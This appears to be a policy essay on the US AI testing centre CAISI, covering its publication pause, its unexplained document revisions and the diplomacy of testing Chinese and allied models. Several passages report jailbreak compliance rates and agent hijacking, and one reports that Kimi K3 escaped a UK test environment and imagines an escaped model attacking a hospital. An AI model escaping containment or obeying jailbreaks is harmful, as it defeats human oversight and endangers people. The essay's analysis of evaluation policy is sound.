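The argument over secrecy began with CAISI's first report on a foreign developer. Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes AI models with the safeguards removed, so he has a stake in how governments treat open models. Some of his objections are good, and others are wrong.

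He is right that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware, but NIST did not claim to have found any. He also complained that the government confused DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with the downloaded weights, which don't. This is a fair criticism of Lutnick's warning about relying on foreign AI, but a weaker criticism of the tests, because CAISI ran them on the weights and the hijacking results apply to anyone who builds an agent on those weights.

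Hartford also objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI had included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, but he was right that Llama and Mistral were missing. One American open-weight model is too few to show whether weak safeguards are typical of Chinese models or of open models generally. He added that gpt-oss was "hilariously easy to jailbreak", while NIST reported that the American models together answered only 8% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. Both statements could be true if they refer to different jailbreaks. Anyone can download gpt-oss, so if CAISI published the jailbreak it used, a researcher could check this in a day.

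His best point may be that CAISI tested for only one kind of political slant. The questions measured whether models repeated Chinese Communist Party claims, so the American models naturally did well, but the test couldn't show whether those models repeat American political claims.

The report's defenders mostly praised its conclusions. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped the report would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said it confirmed long-standing warnings and compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids". In the comments Axios reported, neither man discussed whether CAISI had tested the models properly.

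A better defence is that the difference between complying with 94% of malicious requests and complying with 8% is too large to blame on a slightly unfair setting. CAISI's later findings in favour of Chinese models also count against simple bias. The measurements therefore look broadly sound, but the choice of questions and the secretary's commentary were political. Readers who saw only the press release would have had trouble separating the measurements from the politics, because Lutnick's remarks came before the key findings.

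### Who decides what CAISI publishes

The Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, ordered CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports while the government put the executive order on unreleased models into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the decision to fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to share its results inside the government.

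That reason applies much more to unreleased American models than to Chinese ones that anyone can download. CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models in July, so the pause either ended quickly or exempted foreign models. If it exempted only foreign models, the public would learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models and little about those of American ones, and CAISI would look more like a trade body.

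Members of both parties objected to the pause. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on June 30. He accepted that the NSA should help protect critical infrastructure, but asked that CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that the DeepSeek findings had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products and that published results help private researchers build better tests.

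Ro Khanna's letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published on August 13, went further. It objected to two things: that CAISI had no permanent director, and that it no longer published findings on propaganda in Chinese models. Khanna asked for answers by September 1 to four groups of questions:

- why the White House had removed two directors, and why CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements and stopped publishing reports
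- how the department would respond to the weak safeguards of Kimi K3
- how it would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models without a permanent director
- whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship

The letter is unreliable about how one director left. It asks why the White House "abruptly ousted" both directors, but an earlier paragraph says the second, Chris Fall, resigned, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) also reported a resignation. The first, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, did lose the job after four days, which Transformer attributed partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

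The complaint about propaganda is easier to check. CAISI published censorship scores for Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, but its later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain none. The reported order to stop publishing can't fully explain this, because the V4 Pro report came out on May 1, about a month before the order. CAISI may have dropped the subject to save time, or officials may have lost interest in it, but nobody has explained the change publicly.

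After Khanna's deadline, CAISI published results for one more Chinese model, GLM-5.3, in September. On October 12, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, so they were probably already overseeing it when Budd sent them his request.

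By November 8, the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

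A lawsuit has had little more success in getting information. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices over the testing framework for unreleased models, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group argued that the administration had retaliated against AI companies before, so the public shouldn't have to trust it to apply secret rules fairly. The government reached an agreement with the group in September, but in November Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

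Congress could protect the centre by writing its duties into law. Transformer reported that a bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would do this, raise the centre's funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Some legislators have considered placing it in the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth.

Moving CAISI to another department might reduce its commercial conflict of interest, but a military or energy department would probably classify more of its work. The British example also suggests that the parent department isn't decisive. UK AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British technology industry, although Britain has fewer leading AI developers to favour. A legal duty to publish would probably matter more. Congress could, for example,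 require CAISI to release its results on any publicly available model within 60 days unless a named official gives a written reason for the delay. CAISI could still keep biology questions or backdoors secret, but that official would be responsible for the decision.

### How CAISI handles corrections

Readers also need to know when a published result has changed. CAISI's documents often have two dates and no explanation.

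| Document | Original date | Evidence of a later change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek press release | September 30, 2025 | Marked as updated November 20, 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation | May 1, 2026 | Marked as updated May 2, 2026 | None |
| GLM-5.2 report | July 8, 2026 | Cites a company valuation from July 17 | None |
| Kimi K3 assessment | July 23, 2026 | Marked as updated August 12, 2026 | None |

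The GLM-5.2 report is the oddest case, because it is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17, 2026". CAISI finished its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17, and someone probably updated the company background that day. The valuation doesn't affect the test results, but it shows that someone edited the document after its cover date, and readers can't tell whether anything else changed.

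An explanation matters more when the numbers themselves differ, as GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores do. A sentence about new settings or a repeated run would have saved readers from guessing why.

CAISI has done better on other occasions by disclosing the limits of its comparisons. When it published the censorship scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST warned that the test now had more questions, so readers should not compare the scores with those in the DeepSeek report. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI disclosed that it had left one benchmark out of its cost comparison because of technical problems with an American model's run.

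NIST also has a good model for corrections in its own publications. SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, includes a table of corrections with the date, page and wording of each change. CAISI could add a similar table to its evaluations and keep the earlier versions online. It could also publish a checksum for each version, so that someone who quoted a score could later show that it had been there.

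## How testing foreign models affects relations between states

CAISI writes its reports mainly for Americans, but foreign governments may read them and see a published weakness as an attack on one of their companies. The United States tests a rival's models without asking permission, while Britain relies on an ally's companies to share theirs before release.

### What Beijing objects to

On October 19, 2026, DHS published an order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies. China's Commerce Ministry protested the next day, saying it was "strongly dissatisfied" and telling the United States to revoke its "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to The Korea Times. It argued that the order harmed Chinese companies and disregarded what the two presidents had agreed. The ministry did not dispute any test result in the remarks that the newspaper reported, but this shows little about its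 opinion of CAISI's measurements, because DHS had hardly used them.

Chinese state media have made similar complaints about sanctions. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could impose sanctions if it found that foreign models were "stealing from US companies" through distillation. *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quoted the trade researcher Zhou Mi, who blamed "anxiety" among American politicians. The article doesn't mention CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published five days earlier, but it cites without objection evaluations that put the Chinese model Kimi K3 close to the best closed models in the world.

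Some Chinese writers distrust the testing itself. When Huxiu's editors introduced the American proposal for rapid government assessments, they dismissed talk of "security threats" as lobbying. On this view, even an accurate test is the first step towards a ban. The House committees gave this suspicion some support when they cited federal testing at the start of an investigation that ended with calls for broad bans.

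Beijing seems to care most about commercial damage. It has vowed to retaliate if Washington targets Chinese AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. When the United States tightened its rules on advanced chips in November, Zhou said China's response would depend on how much the rules hurt Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. By that standard, a published test score matters little to Beijing unless it drives customers away or officials use it to justify a restriction.

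It is harder to tell how the developers see the tests. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on schedule, four days after the joint assessment. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, but the tests may not have prompted the delay.

### Whether testing is on the US-China agenda

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September as part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

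The table shows how officials have described the subjects of these talks. It draws on TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, The Business Times, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

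| Date (2026) | Speaker | Subjects | Testing mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Bessent | A "protocol" on AI, partly to keep models away from non-state actors | No |
| September 20 | Bessent | Notification of national security incidents; common goals and threats | No |
| September 26 | Both governments, as reported by Chinese state media | AI risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | No |
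| November 10 | Bessent | Testing models before release; keeping human judgment in command | Yes |
| November 19 | Xi | Guarding against safety risks; keeping AI under human control | No |
| Late November | Bessent | Human involvement in military decisions | No |

Testing is on the American list, but China has not publicly put it on its own. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), a Chinese report of the speech, described this as an American hope. The Chinese wording, "risks and benefits", is broad enough to include testing if both sides want it to.

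Exchanging best practices would also be a modest step. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could compare how they measure hacking skill without testing each other's models or accepting each other's results.

The summit in Shenzhen on November 19 did not settle the matter. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither government put this in a written statement, VOA reported. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on November 27. It is unclear whether that round took place or covered testing.

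If the two sides take up testing before release, it would matter more for Chinese models than for American ones, because Chinese developers more often publish their models' weights and can't take them back afterwards. Bessent's aim of keeping models away from non-state actors is also impossible for a model that anyone can download. Washington would in effect be asking Chinese developers to test models before publishing them and sometimes not to publish them at all. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a Chinese company can postpone a release, but Beijing has promoted open models abroad and would be giving up something it values.

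The choice of officials may also cause trouble, because Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the AI talks, also negotiate tariffs. A dispute about a model can therefore become part of a trade bargain. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that separate meetings on difficult subjects, such as chip exports, might improve the atmosphere. The two sides left export controls out of the AI discussion in September, but a month later the Commerce Ministry responded to the DeepSeek order by urging Washington to make full use of the AI dialogue, which would bring a trade grievance back into it.

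The incident channel could also help when a test itself causes an incident. Kimi K3 reportedly escaped from a test environment that UK AISI had developed. If a Chinese model escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a hospital's computers, officials might first suspect a Chinese attack. The testers would need a quick way to explain what had happened, as would a Chinese laboratory if an American model escaped during its tests. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the governments had defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel.

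### What China does about American models

The Chinese and American governments have similar worries about each other's AI models. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story published by Prothom Alo.

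But Chinese officials can't check this fear the way CAISI can check its own. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the weights of either model and don't offer their services in China. A Chinese laboratory would need Anthropic's permission to study Mythos as closely as CAISI can study GLM-5.3, and would almost certainly not get it. The Chinese government therefore has to rely partly on evaluations published by the American and British governments, so it has reason to want more of them.

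Chinese laboratories test the American models they can access. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covered American as well as Chinese models. The laboratory tested them for risks such as hacking, biological weapons and self-replication, and concluded that none had crossed the "red lines" it had set. The report is more like UK AISI's research than CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, because the laboratory was not trying to rank one country's models against another's.

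China has no obvious counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American institutes, but its main job is to represent China in international discussions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025) that it did not seem to have the structure to test frontier models independently. It is a coalition of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one of them. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The association may have changed since the study appeared in June 2025. If it hasn't, CAISI could discuss principles with it but would need another organization to repeat a benchmark.

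Other Chinese institutions might do that work. According to Reuters, Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and provide for independent bodies and researchers to test open models. Chinese government advisers at a forum in Hong Kong in December rejected American calls to slow AI development but favoured safety standards and cooperation with the United States, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. One of them, Gong Ke, compared AI to civil aviation, where companies must report incidents but still build new aircraft.

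### Britain's access to American models

Britain's dispute with Washington has been about access to models. UK AISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so it can lose access without anyone breaking a law. In September 2026, several media outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had assessed them, according to an AFP story in Japan Today, *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. In a letter published that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported.

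In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI's scientists "are now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models". He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had not yet released to the public. AFP described this as a reversal of the White House's position, but Narayan did not say that testing had resumed. He spoke of "retaining" access, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost it more widely. The reported request also concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google's cooperation doesn't show that AISI can now test Mythos 5.1.

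There is a reasonable case for the American request. Giving more people early access to a model that is very good at hacking raises the risk that someone will leak or misuse it. American officials may also want to learn what a model can do before any other government does, even a friendly one.

However, the request has a drawback for developers and American users. According to the safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, UK AISI found vulnerabilities that the companies could then fix. If AISI has to wait for the American review, and the developer releases the model as soon as that review ends, AISI will find such flaws only after customers have started using the model.

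Britain has few ways to prevent this from happening again. A company that has to choose between a voluntary agreement with Britain and a request from its own government will probably follow its own government. Narayan acknowledged this, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's access to Kimi K3 is more secure than its access to models from Britain's closest ally, because no Chinese company can take back weights that British testers have already downloaded.

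Britain's main asset is its testers' skill. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that people in the industry regard Britain as the best in the world at this work. Microsoft has a partnership with AISI, so he is not a neutral judge, but the vulnerabilities that AISI found support his claim. Developers who benefit from the institute's work have a reason to argue in Washington for its access to models.

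### What allies have tested together

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 benefited both CAISI and UK AISI. It combined ExploitBench, which CAISI had already used on GLM-5.2, with UK AISI's simulated company network. CAISI gained a co-author from outside the US government, which made the report harder to dismiss as American trade policy. UK AISI gained a joint publication with a government whose companies it depends on. The publication protected UK AISI only briefly, since reports of the White House request appeared about two months later.

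A second institute adds more credibility to a result the more independent it is. The suspicious buyer described earlier thinks that CAISI would condemn 60% of safe foreign models, so a bad report from CAISI raises the buyer's estimate that a model is unsafe only from 50% to 61%. Suppose this buyer trusts the British institute more and thinks it condemns 95% of unsafe models, as CAISI does, but only 30% of safe ones. If the two institutes test separately and both condemn the model, the estimate rises to 83%, because both would condemn about 90% of unsafe models (0.95 × 0.95) but only 18% of safe ones (0.6 × 0.3), and 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.18) is about 0.83. If they share the same tests and make the same mistakes, the estimate can stay as low as 61%. A single joint report like the one on Kimi K3 probably falls somewhere in between.

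A larger group of governments has also tested models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include most of the allied AI institutes. In one exercise, they tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States is not on that list, though its institute had helped lead an earlier exercise in November 2024.

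Testing foreign models suits a group of countries. An American tester can't easily judge whether an answer in Kiswahili is harmful, and machine translation misses a good deal. A model's answers can also vary by language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, repeated Communist Party positions far more often in Chinese than in English.

The network has so far learned little about testing a rival's models. The 2024 exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, and the language exercise used models from France's Mistral and America's Google. All these models were open-weight and came from member countries, so no government had reason to complain. If the network tested Qwen or GLM in the same way, alongside Llama and Mistral, its results would be harder to dismiss than CAISI's, because Kenya and Singapore have no AI company competing for Alibaba's customers on the scale that American companies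 do.

### Whether public tests harm cooperation

People who think public tests harm cooperation can describe a plausible chain of events. CAISI publishes a Chinese model's weaknesses, an American minister uses them to praise American companies, and legislators cite them in calls for a ban. Beijing concludes the tests were a pretext. Chinese developers then have less reason to explain their models to foreign testers, and Chinese officials have less reason to discuss safety with people who might use the discussion against them.

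Most of these steps have happened, but there is no sign of the last one in the diplomatic record. CAISI published its results for GLM-5.3 on September 17, 2026, after two other reports on Chinese models in July. Bessent and He held their AI talks three days later, and the two governments announced the dialogue within ten days. When Beijing protested against the DeepSeek order in October, it asked Washington to use the dialogue more fully. The leaders also met in Shenzhen three days after the United States announced new chip restrictions, which hurt Chinese companies much more than any benchmark score did.

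This evidence covers only a few months, and the two governments had other reasons to cooperate. The trade truce was about to expire, and Xi wanted stable relations before a party congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times. Tests might do more harm when those reasons are weaker. For now, the bans and chip rules seem to cause much more friction than the tests do.

Diplomacy could also damage testing. If a critical report is ready shortly before a summit, a government that wants a friendly meeting has a reason to delay the report. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the reported pause in CAISI's publications began in June, before the dialogue. A legal deadline for publishing results would protect officials from this pressure, because they could tell the other side that the law required them to publish.

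The case for shared measurements begins with the similar fears that the United States and China have about AI. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since cancelled the most important American one, an executive order by President Biden. Similar wording also doesn't show that the two governments would accept the same test.

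*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a Chinese-led report for the World Internet Conference, called for coordinated safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Zeng Yi heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge. The report's contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but none from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models CAISI has tested. The report does not represent any country's position.

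The best historical evidence comes from nuclear testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of probably exceeding the limit. It relied on distant earthquake sensors, and the two sides disagreed about how to convert the readings into explosive power because the rock under their test sites differed. In 1988 each side brought its own instruments to the other's site and measured an explosion there. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

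The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro was similar, since CAISI reported that the model lagged by eight months and DeepSeek reported two. But the nuclear dispute was easier to settle because the two governments had already agreed on a limit, a kiloton means the same thing to everyone, and a bomb, unlike an AI model, cannot be trained to do well on a test. Relations between the two governments had also improved by 1988, so the measurements may have helped them finish an agreement they already wanted.

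Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump feels freer to approve AI talks because he believes the United States is ahead. If so, CAISI's estimates of how far China lags may have made the dialogue easier, roughly the opposite of what critics of the tests would expect. Chan also thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Telling the developer first

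Governments could reduce friction between states by showing a developer the results before publishing them. Unlike notice before a test, this gives the developer no chance to prepare for it. CAISI could send Z.ai a draft, allow a week for comments, and publish the reply with the report.

Giving Chinese companies a week to comment would make it harder for them to claim afterwards that CAISI had run the model badly. It would also make their treatment a little less unequal, since American developers already get more than this through agreements with CAISI that are partly meant to help them improve their products. The delay would do users little harm unless a model is as new as Kimi K3 was and its weights are about to be released, in which case testers could give the company a day.

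CAISI should assume that the Chinese government will see whatever it sends Z.ai. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report security flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts, but the National Intelligence Law would let the state ask for the details anyway. Z.ai is also on the Entity List, so CAISI's lawyers might have to check whether the agency could send the company unpublished technical details. CAISI could safely share scores and settings, but not the text of working attacks, especially if the same attacks work on American models.

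### Telling its government first

Telling the developer's government about test results before publication is less useful when the results are ordinary. Chinese officials can't correct a benchmark score, and they might use the time to press for a delay. A few hours' notice through the embassy would avoid surprising them, with little downside, but they would still protest if a ban followed.

Both governments would have reason to act quickly on a serious finding, such as a widely used Chinese model that could escape its controls and attack other systems without being told to. The new incident channel would be the natural way to tell Beijing. A backdoor would be the hardest case, because a report to Beijing might warn the people who planted it. In that case, testers should first tell the model's users and the companies that host it.

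The reported American request to OpenAI and Anthropic was also a way of telling one's own government first, since it gave Washington time to study the models before an ally did. A fixed limit on such reviews would help among allies. If the American review lasted no more than the 30 days in the White House order, and developers then gave AISI at least two weeks with the model before release, both governments could test it before the public had it.

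### Inviting tests in return

A government that tests a rival's models could invite the rival to test its own. It would give up almost nothing by doing this with open-weight models, because a Chinese laboratory can already download OpenAI's gpt-oss. The two sides could agree on a public benchmark, the number of attempts and the token limit, then each run the same tests on gpt-oss and GLM-5.2. If their scores matched, neither could easily call the other's measurements propaganda. If the scores differed, the testers could check the settings for the reason.

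Such an exchange wouldn't cover the models Chen is worried about. The White House reportedly objected to early British access, so it would be unlikely to let a Chinese laboratory test Mythos. China would be just as unlikely to hand over an unreleased model with military uses. Each government could instead run the agreed tests on its own closed models and exchange the scores, but neither could check the other's. A third country could do the testing if both trusted it. Singapore is one possibility, since it has helped lead the international network's exercises and has good relations with both.

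Some subjects are also unsuitable for shared tests. A shared hacking benchmark can help train a model to hack better, and a shared biology test would reveal what each side thinks a weapon-maker needs to know. A test of whether an agent stays inside its environment, or stops when told to, reveals much less. It would also fit both governments' public statements. Xi wants AI to remain "under human control", and Bessent wants human judgment "firmly in command".
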